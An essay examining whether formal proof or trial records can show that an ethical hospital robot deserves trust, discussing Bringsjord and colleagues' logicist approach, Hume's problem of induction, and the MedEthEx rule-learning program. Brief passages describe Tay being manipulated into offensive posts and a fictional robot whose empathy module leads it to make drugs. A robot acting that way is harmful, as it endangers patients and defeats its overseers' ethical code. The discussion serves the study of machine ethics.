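# Can a Robot Be Trusted to Act Ethically? Formal Proof and the Evidence of Past Trials

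## Ethical robots, proof and testing: the basic ideas

Before a hospital lets a robot work on a ward overnight, someone has to decide whether patients and staff can rely on it to act ethically. The robot will be alone with sick people for hours, and it could hurt them by what it does or fails to do. Its supplier may offer either of two kinds of evidence. One is a mathematical proof that the robot's software follows the rules the hospital has chosen. The other is a log of trials in which engineers put the robot through hundreds of situations and recorded that it behaved well in each.

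Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, called proof and testing the deductive and inductive approaches, and argued for the deductive one. Their example was an intensive care unit with two robots on night duty. One patient is on life support, and the other is in severe pain that only a very costly drug controls. A robot could switch off the life support so that five people on waiting lists get organs, or withhold the drug to save the hospital money. Suppose for now that the hospital's robot only carries medicines round a ward at night, gives patients the doses a doctor has ordered, and calls a nurse when anything is unclear. It can still do harm, for instance by bringing a painkiller hours late or badgering someone who has refused a pill.

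### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own choices conform to ethical standards. It differs from the ethics of using machines, which concerns the conduct of people. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one round the room, whereas a Roomba, the robotic kind, finds its own way. Even a very simple machine can behave in ways that raise ethical questions. The Andersons describe a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on the medication's importance, while a relative watches over the internet. The Andersons object that this is no way to treat a competent adult, and that she may not know anyone is watching.

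The philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines whose designers have built the ethics in from machines that work it out themselves. A cash machine programmed not to cheat anyone is an *implicit* ethical agent. An *explicit* ethical agent represents its situation, identifies the actions open to it and assesses them by some ethical theory, much as a chess program assesses moves. The ward robot is implicit if its program has no way to release a drug without an order, and explicit if it checks a rule about orders before each act. In either case, the hospital has to ask whether it can rely on the robot.

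The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. Waldrop used it in *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), an essay that discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. Accounts of who founded the field differ. The roboticist Alan Winfield credits Colin Allen and colleagues, according to *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024). In *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) trace it to the Andersons' own research, which began around the turn of the century and produced a first workshop paper in 2004.

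The early landmark, on either account, is a symposium that AAAI (2005), then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held with the two Andersons and Chris Armen as chairs. AAAI published nineteen papers from it. One described a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, others took up Asimov's laws and the legal status of machines, and Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello contributed a forerunner of their 2006 argument. Their subject was *deontic logic*, a formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, a researcher whose paper the organisers had turned down complained that every paper about implementation relied on logic except Marcello Guarini's, which used artificial neural networks. (The count may be a little too neat, since another paper had the title *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*)

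Susan Leigh Anderson describes the field's main purpose as ensuring that autonomous systems behave ethically towards people. How to check that they do is a harder question. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) surveyed the systems that researchers had built and found no agreement on which ethical theory suits which domain, which technique suits which theory, or how to validate such systems objectively.

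### Deduction and induction

Logicians call an argument *valid* when the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. Reasoning that aims at this guarantee is deduction. For example:

> The robot gives no drug that a doctor has not ordered.
>
> No doctor has ordered morphine for the patient in bed 4.
>
> Therefore the robot does not give morphine to the patient in bed 4.

The argument about bed 4 is valid because no possible situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Validity depends on the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. If a technician has loaded the wrong software and the robot ignores orders, the argument is still valid, but its conclusion may be wrong. A valid argument with true premises is *sound*, a standard term used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*.

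An inductive inference supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it:

> On each of 400 trial nights, the robot gave no drug without a doctor's order. Therefore, it will give no drug without a doctor's order tonight.

Here the premise can be true and the conclusion false. For example, the pharmacy may have changed its labels today, and the robot may misread one. The premise still gives the conclusion some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains that inductive support comes in degrees, which a logician may try to place on a numerical scale. Other things being equal, 400 nights without an error support the conclusion better than four do.

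New information also affects the two arguments differently. Suppose the hospital learns that the supplier updated the robot's software this afternoon. The 400 nights still happened, but they now support the conclusion about tonight much less, because the robot was running different software then. News of the update can also cast doubt on the first premise of the argument about bed 4, but nothing the hospital could learn would make that argument invalid.

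Anyone can turn the inductive argument into a valid one by adding a premise, such as that the robot will behave tonight as it did in the trials, but the uncertainty then lies in that premise. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what could justify inferences from past instances to new ones, and he found no satisfactory argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume allowed for two types of argument. A demonstrative argument would produce the wrong kind of conclusion, and a probable one would be circular, since it would take the past as a guide to the future. Hume did not dispute that people draw inferences from past to future all the time.

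Philosophers disagree about exactly how to distinguish deduction from induction. Some textbook authors say it depends on the arguer's intentions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this has the odd result that the same argument can be deductive when one person gives it and inductive when another does. A hospital doesn't need to settle that dispute to assess an argument about the robot. It can ask whether the conclusion could be false while all the premises were true and, if so, how likely that is.

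### Mathematical induction and learning from cases

Mathematical induction is, despite its name, a form of deduction. Mathematicians use it to prove that a statement holds for every whole number from zero upwards. If P(n) means "the statement holds for n", they prove that P(0) is true and that, for every k, if P(k) is true then P(k + 1) is true. It follows that P(n) is true for every n.

Suppose the ward robot's program keeps a running total of the morphine it has released to one patient during the night, and the limit is 20 mg. Let P(n) be the statement that after n steps of the program the total is at most 20 mg. At the start the total is zero, so P(0) holds. Now assume P(k). In its next step the program either releases nothing, which leaves the total unchanged, or releases a dose, which it does only after checking that the new total would not exceed 20 mg. P(k + 1) holds either way, so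 the total stays within the limit however long the program runs. We can prove this without watching the program run. If someone instead watched the total stay within the limit for ten thousand steps and expected the same of the next step, they would be reasoning inductively in the philosopher's sense.

Paulson says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that mathematical induction has nothing to do with induction from past cases. The two are still easy to confuse. Bringsjord and colleagues criticise the inductive approach to trust, but they also want the reasoning software that human overseers would use to include mathematical induction.

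Learning ethical rules from cases also involves induction, in the philosopher's sense. Some researchers have a program generalise from cases that people have already judged, such as patients who refused a drug, to a principle that covers new ones. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) classes such methods as bottom-up and those that start from a theory as top-down. The inference can fail because the next patient may not fit the principle. But it concerns what the robot ought to do, whereas the trial log is evidence about whether the robot will do it. A hospital could demand a proof that the robot follows a rule learned from cases, or it could write the rule by hand and rely on trials.

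### Specifications, proofs and models

Someone has to define good behaviour before a proof or a trial can be useful. The hospital starts from an *ethical code*, the set of ethical rules or principles people choose to govern the robot. One of them might be "Do not leave patients in pain." Bringsjord and colleagues noted that machines in 2006 could not work directly with sentences like that. Language models now can, but a proof still needs a statement with one exact meaning.

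Such a statement is a *specification*, a precise description of the behaviour that the hospital requires. For the rule about pain, it might read: if a doctor's order for a painkiller falls due at time t, and the patient has not refused it, then by t + 10 minutes the robot has either delivered the dose or alerted a nurse. Somebody had to choose the ten-minute limit, because it cannot be derived by logic alone.

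A *proof* is a finite series of steps, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Bringsjord and colleagues introduce the idea with a very short proof about two sentences, p and q. Let p be "the robot gives the drug" and q be "a doctor has ordered the drug". The premise is that if p then q. Assume that no doctor has ordered the drug, and suppose that the robot gives it anyway. By the premise, a doctor has ordered it, which contradicts the assumption. So the robot does not give it. In symbols the theorem is (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), where the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Logic Theorist, one of the first artificial intelligence programs, proved it in 1956 to great fanfare.

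A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof line by line and accepts it only if each step applies a permitted rule. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote their example in NDL, a language Arkoudas had invented, and when they ran it the software returned the theorem. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, and is done by a different kind of program, an automated theorem prover. With a checker, the hospital does not have to follow the mathematics or take the supplier's word for it, though it does depend on the checker. A logician can show that a conclusion does not follow by giving a *counter-model*, a situation in which all the premises hold and the conclusion fails. For example, without the premise about doctors' orders, a ward where the robot hands out drugs to anyone who asks is a counter-model to the claim about bed 4.

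Engineers use the word *model* more loosely, for a simplified mathematical description of a system and its surroundings. A model of the ward might record which room the robot is in, whether its drug drawer is open and which orders are current, but leave out the wet floor. Paulson points out that programmers routinely work from such simplifications. They assume a machine with a certain amount of memory that executes their programming language correctly, and they usually do not plan for faulty hardware or overheating. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a design or program, as represented in the model, satisfies its specification.

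### Trust and trustworthiness

People can trust a robot that does not deserve it or distrust one that does, so Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Night staff who find a hospital robot pleasant may stop checking its doses even though it misreads labels, which is over-trust. Staff on the next ward may leave a good robot unused. Trust is *calibrated* when it accurately reflects the system's trustworthiness. A proof or a trial log is evidence about trustworthiness, and the hospital wants it so that staff have some basis for trusting or distrusting the robot. Bringsjord and colleagues speak of "establishing trust", but they discuss grounds for concluding that people *should* trust the software. Whether the nurses then do trust it is a question for psychology.

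Many philosophers would hesitate to speak of trusting a robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, most of them think trust is a kind of reliance that involves something more. For Annette Baier, the extra element is the possibility of betrayal. In the entry's example, a person whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. On this view, the hospital relies on the robot but trusts the engineers who wrote the specification and the technician who kept the log. A supplier who quietly dropped the bad nights from the log would have betrayed the hospital, but a robot that left a patient without a painkiller because of a broken sensor would not have.

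Everyday speech uses the word "trust" less strictly. People say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, Viehoff (2023) observes, or that they do not trust a vacuum robot to clean the flat properly. Duenser and Douglas allow for both uses with a "duality of trust", in which a user relies on the technology and trusts its supplier. The hospital can call its robot trustworthy in the everyday sense, provided it is clear that this means the robot will do what its ethical code requires under the conditions in which the hospital intends to use it. The robot does not need a conscience to meet this definition. Because the definition includes those conditions, a robot that is trustworthy by day, with nurses in every room, may not be trustworthy at three in the morning.

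## The argument that proof earns trust and trials do not

Bringsjord and colleagues began with three "driving questions". How can we ensure that robots always behave ethically? How can we know ahead of time, from reasons stated in clear English, that they will? And how can we know in advance that the ethical code their overseers chose is what will constrain them? A spotless record does not answer the last two. A hospital whose robot has never hurt anyone may not know why, and the hospital's ethical code may not be the reason.

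### Joy's pessimism and the reply to it

The authors wrote that some people answer "We can't!", and they cited Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might lead to human extinction. He worried partly that robots could one day copy themselves, so one bad robot could become many, while a bomb goes off only once. As a programmer, he had also spent twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and thought they were "not nearly there yet". "My personal experience suggests we tend to overestimate our design abilities," he wrote. Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy even raised the possibility of voluntarily giving up research in these fields.

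Bringsjord and colleagues took the pessimists to hold that AI will inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally, though Joy himself said only that the future would more than likely turn out worse than some people imagined. They replied that engineers can rule out such robots by requiring a proof, in a deontic logic that humans have selected, that an action is ethically permissible before a robot performs it. *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord 2006), a set of slides from the same year, divided the work into four steps. People choose the ethical theory, principles and rules, write them down in a deontic logic, get a computer to reason in that logic, and then require a proof for every action, which the overseers can read in ordinary English. If the automated reasoning reaches no verdict, the robot stops and people decide.

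Joy might not have found this reassuring, because he doubted that people could build software that works, and the proposal requires much more of it, including a program that reasons about ethics quickly enough to control a robot. The proposal addresses his doubt only if proof can make software reliable in a way his own efforts had not.

The authors gave three reasons for relying on logic. The first was that ethicists from Aristotle onwards have put their theories and dilemmas into sentences and reasoned about them logically. The second was that logic has been remarkably effective in AI and computer science. The third was that mechanised proofs are perhaps the most effective tool for establishing trust.

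### The trust argument, premise by premise

The passage on trust is only a paragraph long and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should not let a robot that could do serious harm act on its own unless they have established that its software deserves trust.
2. There are only two ways to establish this. One is to prove that the software will behave as expected. The other is to watch it do well on test cases and infer that it will go on doing so.
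3. Success on every test case is compatible with bad behaviour later.
4. So the inference from test cases is unreliable.
5. An unreliable inference cannot establish that software deserves trust.
6. A proof that the software will behave as expected can establish it.
7. Therefore, people should let such a robot act on its own only if they have a proof that its software will behave as expected.

The authors did not state premises 1 and 5, although they came close to premise 1 when they called it "manifestly imprudent" to deploy a robot that could end a life without first establishing that it won't. Their conclusion, that a logic-based approach would seem to be prudent, was also softer than line 7.

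Premise 1 is reasonable, but refusing a robot can also harm patients. If patients now wait two hours for pain relief because a hospital ward is short of staff, keeping an unproved robot out is not automatically the safe choice.

Premise 3 is plainly true. Premise 6 needs more care, because "proof" could mean two things. The proposed method proves that *actions* are permissible, whereas the trust argument requires a proof about what the *software* will do. A robot could have a flawless proof that bringing the painkiller is permissible and then, through a programming error, bring something else. To rule out such errors, someone must also prove that the program carries out only actions it has proved permissible, and that second proof will have premises about the robot and the ward that could be false.

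### Are proof and trials the only two ways?

Hospitals decide whether to trust a new surgeon by looking at her training, asking her former colleagues, and listening to how she explains a difficult decision. They seldom rely on a proof or a set of test cases. A robot's supplier can offer similar evidence, such as an account of how its engineers worked, the history of its earlier robots, or a report by an outside inspector. This evidence is neither a proof nor a run of this robot's software on test cases.

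In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino think people will come to trust robots through repeated good experiences and through decisions that can be predicted beforehand and explained afterwards. Suppose the ward robot skips a dose, and its log shows which rule it applied, to which order, and what it read on the chart. A nurse who checks the log can learn why the robot skipped the dose, rather than knowing only that the patient came to no harm.

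A defender of the trust argument could reply that all such evidence is inductive in the broad sense, since it supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. That would make the list complete, because every argument is either valid or not. But the objection in the trust argument concerns success on trials, which is then only one kind of inductive evidence. The defender would need a further argument about the other kinds.

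Trials can also amount to a proof. A component with three yes-or-no inputs can face only eight combinations. An engineer who tries all eight has proved how it behaves, provided it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. A robot on a hospital ward meets too many situations for anyone to try them all, but the lock on its drug drawer may have few enough input combinations to test every one.

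### Two meanings of "unreliable"

The argument's main weakness is in premises 4 and 5. Bringsjord and colleagues use "unreliable" to mean that the premises (success on trials) can all be true while the conclusion (desired behaviour in the future) is false. That is the definition of a deductively invalid argument. In everyday speech, though, an unreliable method is one that often gives wrong results.

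Suppose the robot has passed all its trials, and let *e* be the chance that it still does something seriously wrong in its first year on the ward. The hospital wants to know whether *e* is closer to one in three or one in a billion. The inference from the trials is not valid in either case, so its invalidity shows only that such a failure is possible.

An inference can be invalid but rarely wrong. Doctors prescribe a drug because it helped patients in clinical trials, and medicine could hardly do without such inferences. A valid argument will often lead people to false conclusions if it relies on a premise that is often false, such as that every box labelled morphine contains morphine.

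If "unreliable" means "not deductively valid", then premise 4 follows from premise 3, but there is no reason to accept premise 5, because people establish many things well enough to act on them using arguments that are not valid. If it means "often wrong", premise 5 is plausible, but premise 4 does not follow, because the fact that the authors cite establishes only a lack of deductive validity.

Even when lives are at stake, a standard that rules out any possibility of error would exclude proofs as well as trials, since a proof's premises may be false. It is better to compare how much doubt each kind of evidence leaves. If a hospital is 95% sure that all the premises of a valid argument are true, it should be at least 95% sure of the conclusion. Now suppose it is 99.9% sure that a trial log is accurate, and thinks that a robot with such a log has a 99% chance of behaving well tonight. It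 should then be at least 98.9% sure that the robot will behave well (0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.989). With these made-up figures, the argument from trials gives the better assurance even though it is invalid. With other figures the proof would, so knowing which argument is valid is not enough to decide which gives more assurance.

### Hume, Skyrms and two readings of the objection

On the unreliability of induction, the paper cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose textbook *Choice and Chance* sets out Hume's problem of how to justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Skyrms considers the natural reply that induction deserves our confidence because it has worked. He imagines a rival who expects the future to be unlike the past. The rival's predictions have nearly always failed, but by the rival's reasoning, this is an excellent reason to expect them to succeed next time. Each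 method is justified by its own standard, so meeting that standard cannot show which method is right.

Skyrms also separates two ideas that the word "unreliable" blurs. He calls an argument inductively strong if it is not deductively valid but its conclusion is unlikely to be false when its premises are true. So Skyrms, whose book the authors cite for the weakness of induction, accepts that some inductive arguments are good.

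Readers can take the objection to trials in a sceptical or a practical way. On the sceptical reading, which no hospital follows in practice, no past record supports any prediction. Four hundred nights without an error are then no better evidence than four, and there is no more reason to expect an error tonight from a robot that gave a wrong dose on every one of those nights than from one that never did.

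The sceptical reading would also hurt the authors' case more than it helped. It would rule out Joy's pessimism, which rests on his experience with unreliable software, but also their own second reason, because the past effectiveness of logic in computer science is a track record too. The authors also argue inductively, and sensibly, in two other places. They raised the question of how anyone knows that their intensive-care example works, and answered that they had carried out and demonstrated the implementation. They also expected their general method to become easier to apply because it had done so between their first implementation and their second.

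On the practical reading, past records do support predictions, but the records that a supplier can feasibly collect are too weak when a mistake could kill someone. This is the reading that the authors need, and there are signs that it is what they had in mind. They wrote that the need to know that ethical behaviour is guaranteed grows as the stakes rise, which would make little sense if all records were worthless at any stakes. Bringsjord put the point more luridly in the slides: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." (Enumerative induction is the inference from many observed cases to the next one, or to all.)

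The practical reading, however, does not follow from Hume's argument or from the definition of validity. Whether it is right depends on how many trials the supplier ran, how closely they resembled real nights, and how small a chance of disaster the hospital will accept. The paper gives no figures, but 400 quiet nights can hardly show that a fatal error will happen less than once in a million. The answer may also differ between rules on the same ward. Trials might be enough to show that the robot seldom badgers patients who have refused a pill, but far from enough to show that it will never release a lethal dose.

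The third driving question raises a separate difficulty for trials, which is that many different rules could have produced the same record of what the robot did. Suppose one program releases no drug without a doctor's order. Another does the same until 1 January, after which it releases whatever a patient asks for. Every trial before that date fits both programs equally well. Nelson Goodman made this kind of case a famous philosophical puzzle, which Skyrms also discusses, but for software the problem is also a practical one, since programmers do write code that depends on the date. Someone who inspects the program can quickly tell which of the two rules it follows.

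### How much the authors claimed

"Logic is our only hope," Bringsjord told his audience in the slides. The paper's stated aim was more careful. It was to find a method that "maximizes the probability" that a robot behaves in a certifiably ethical way, meaning that people have access to a proof that each meaningful action is at least permissible. An aim stated in terms of probability is hard to reconcile with dismissing trials because they fall short of certainty. If the hospital wants the highest probability of good behaviour, it should use any relevant evidence.

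Bringsjord and colleagues also said they saw no other approach that would succeed, though they did not claim that all others must fail. They conceded that their method cannot work for every robot in every environment. It cannot be used where people are unable to formulate an ethical code for the robot, and in that case they strongly recommended keeping robots out of life-or-death situations. That advice is sound whether or not one accepts the trust argument. A hospital that relies on trials can follow it too, because it needs to know what counts as a good night before anyone can record one.

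### From single modules to the operating system

Two members of the group, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), later argued in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that the 2006 method is too narrow, because it checks a robot's modules one at a time and enforces no principle on the robot as a whole. They illustrated the danger with a story set in 2084. A worldwide collapse of welfare and medical systems has led to the well-intentioned removal of robots' expensive logic-based controls, and a healthcare company now buys an add-on that gives its robots "deep empathy". One robot looks after a dying man whose six-year-old daughter will be left with nothing. The robot finds among his things a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the empathy module directs it to do the same.

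The formal version of the story is short enough to follow by hand. The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs, and the patient needs money. The robot must therefore have money to give him, which it can get only by selling drugs or by some legal activity. No legal activity is open to it, and selling drugs is illegal, which the designers have forbidden. Each module passes when an engineer checks it alone, but a theorem prover given all the statements together derives a contradiction, because the robot can meet its obligation only by doing something forbidden.

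As a remedy, they proposed an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system between the programs that make the robot's decisions and its sensors and motors. Every plan, and ideally every software change, would have to pass through this layer, which they also wanted engineers to verify formally. A control placed higher up could be disabled, just as car owners can disable a speed limiter with instructions from the internet. They acknowledged that such a layer was far off. Their laboratory had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level, few people anywhere had the training to verify software, and the system they were then building for a real robot did not meet their own requirement.

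A proof about part of a robot, or about last month's version of it, does not establish that today's whole robot deserves trust. Trials have the same limitation, since 400 nights of trials before a software update do not establish that the updated robot deserves trust. But proof can be quicker to repeat. If the statements and the theorem prover are already in place, an engineer can run the check again after each update, whereas repeating 400 nights of trials takes more than a year.

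The group later repeated its warning but accepted a wider range of methods. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, stated that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, proposed AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. In one simulation, their theorem prover took less than a second to prove that the AI must lock an attacker's gun. In another, it took three seconds to prove that the AI must not intervene when someone shoots the attacker to save four police officers. They added that, with lives at stake, they would be "thrilled" if someone could combine machine learning with transparent ethical principles that people can verify. On this view, a robot may use machine learning as long as someone can check the basis for its decisions.

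The group's bigger change was to accept induction itself. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024) wrote that deductive logic alone cannot settle conflicts between reports. If Alice sees a blue cube on the table and Bob, through his glasses, sees an orange sphere, a robot has to judge which is more likely, and new evidence may later change its judgment. They therefore gave their machines an inductive logic, in which a program weighs competing arguments by the likelihood of their claims and checks that each step follows the logic's rules. The conclusion of such an argument can be false even though its premises are true. In the terms of the 2006 paper, the argument is unreliable, yet the group was now willing to let robots act on it. They can hardly maintain, then, that an inference should be rejected just because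 it is not valid. They still insist that people and machines be able to inspect the reasoning.

### Language models and checkable reasoning

Bringsjord has applied the same standard to large language models, which produce text using statistical patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2023), a set of slides for a meeting of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, argued that the language models of the day could not reason validly and were therefore dangerous assistants to intelligence analysts, whose work requires valid reasoning. The slides proposed software that corrects or rejects a model's reasoning while the analyst works. The 2024 paper on inductive logics gave the example of Galactica, a model built to help scientists, which wrote plausible papers that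 cited nonexistent works. The paper extended the same criticism to GPT-4.

Arkoudas, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, has since helped to measure how well large language models reason. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on a range of tasks involving formal proofs. Many of the proofs were in NDL, the language of the 2006 examples, so that a program could check the answers. On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. The best models did well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remained far from solved. Models also often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they rejected when shown it on its own.

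So the flat claim that language models can't reason validly is out of date, but the proposed remedy still applies. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof based only on its steps, regardless of who or what wrote it. A hospital could therefore let even an error-prone language model search for a proof that an action is permissible, as long as the robot doesn't act until a checker has accepted the proof.

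### Known and predictable principles

Alaieri and Vellino make a claim close to the trust argument, but they require predictability instead of proof. They argue that people can trust autonomous robots only if we know which ethical principles the robots apply and the robots apply them deterministically and predictably. They worry about machines that learn on both counts. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay adapted to what people wrote to it, and users soon had it posting racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not foreseen. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, played the champion Lee Se-dol and made both blunders and brilliant moves that its own developers struggled to explain.

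Tay supports Alaieri and Vellino's claim better than AlphaGo does. People who could not explain any of AlphaGo's moves still had good grounds, from its results, to expect it to play well. Alaieri and Vellino seem to allow for this when they count repeated good experience as a source of trust. But they also write that a person has no grounds for trusting a robot without a coherent explanation of its actions, and the two positions are hard to reconcile.

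A hospital also does not need its robot to be strictly deterministic. If two nurses are free and the ward robot calls one at random, nobody can predict which, but the choice is ethically unimportant as long as the robot calls one of them. Predictability is not enough either, since a robot that ignores every patient who cannot speak is entirely predictable. But if the hospital knew that the robot followed this rule, it could object before the first night, instead of learning later from the log which patients had gone without their medicine.

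## Choosing the ethical rules or learning them from cases

If a hospital wants to know its robot's rules before the first night, people can write an ethical code and formalise it, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed. Or they can give a program cases that ethicists have already judged and let it find a rule that fits them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried both in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*.

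Their first program, Jeremy, followed a ready-made code, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which says the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. The team gave up the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong.

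They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie duties*, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each is a real obligation, but a stronger one can override it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but a program needs something more definite.

### From four refusals to a rule

The team's medical program, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: preventing harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy.

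An ethicist scores both actions on each duty. On harm, accepting the refusal scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, −1 for some harm and 0 for none, while trying again gets the opposite score. Benefit works the same way. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for instance because the patient misunderstands the illness or has an irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

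The program learned from four of them. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. In the table, each set of three numbers gives the scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, and the last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
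|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| a drug that eases the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the belief that the cancer has gone | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
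| simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

MedEthEx finds its rule by *inductive logic programming*. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) defines this as a search for logical rules that, together with any background knowledge, entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Here the positive examples are the four differences in the table. The negative examples are the same four with the actions swapped, which reverses every sign.

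The rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences. A program can begin with every minimum at −4, which lets in all the examples, and raise the minimums until the negative ones are out. The antibiotic case has an autonomy difference of +3, while no negative example has more than +2. An autonomy minimum of 3 therefore keeps the antibiotic case and excludes all four negatives. The program then adds clauses for the positive examples that it has not yet covered. It ended with four. Leaving out minimums of −4, which every case meets, one action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

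- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

In English, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as giving each duty a weight and choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum. But Anderson and colleagues rejected that method as not expressive enough. The table supports their judgment, because no positive weights give the right answer in both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases. If the weights are *h*, *b* and *a*, the chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *h* + *b*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* must be more than a third larger than *h* + *b*.

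### What the cases leave open

Once MedEthEx has its rule, it decides by deduction. A theorem prover checks whether the scores satisfy one of the rule's clauses, and it can do this without error. The induction happened earlier, when the program generalized from four cases to a rule for all cases.

Suppose a patient refuses a tablet that makes a blood clot less likely but will not make her feel better. She has heard a false rumour that it is poisonous, so her refusal is not fully autonomous. For harm, benefit and autonomy respectively, trying again scores +1, 0, −1 and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0, +1. The difference in favour of trying again is +2, 0, −2, which satisfies the clause "harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2", so the robot should try again.

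A different rule accepts every fully autonomous refusal. Any other refusal gets one point if accepting it would allow some harm, or two if the harm would be severe, plus points for lost benefit on the same scale. If the total is at least two, the rule is to try again. This rule fits all four training cases. It accepts the antibiotic refusal because it is fully autonomous, and the virus drug refusal because it gets only one point. Chemotherapy and surgery get two points each, so the rule is to try again. But the clot tablet gets only one point, so this rule accepts the refusal.

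The learned rule gives harm more weight than lost benefit, and Anderson and colleagues took this as support for Ross, who held the same view. Yet the points rule weighs the two equally and fits the training cases just as well, so the extra weight on harm came from the way the program fills gaps, not from the cases. No negative example forced the program to raise the minimum for benefit in the clause about harm, so it left the minimum at −4. The team called this kind of extension "somewhat speculative" and would revise a clause if a contrary case turned up.

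They had more than four cases to go on, since they report that the rule also gives the right verdict in the other fourteen. One of those has the same scores as the clot tablet, which counts against the points rule. But anyone who can judge all 18 cases can list the verdicts, and then the robot doesn't need to infer anything from cases. A program has to generalise only when there are too many cases for people to judge, and then nobody can check the whole rule.

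### EthEl, GenEth and the defence of learned rules

The Andersons later used the rule in EthEl, an eldercare system whose work is close to the ward robot's. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how they programmed the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters when the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, and the same details for lost benefit. The robot recalculates its scores as the hours pass, and reminds the patient or emails an overseer once the rule favours doing so. Emailing takes the place of "try again", so the robot is using a rule learned from doctors' attempts at persuasion to decide when to send an email, which extends the rule even further beyond the four cases.

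The article also states the rule differently, leaving out the condition that the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous. In its version, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely violate its duty to promote the patient's welfare. A robot that followed this wording would keep challenging the man who refuses antibiotics for religious reasons, contrary to the ethicists' verdict in the case that the program learned from. The change may only be a simplification for magazine readers, but a hospital that approves a rule in English should check that the program contains the same rule.

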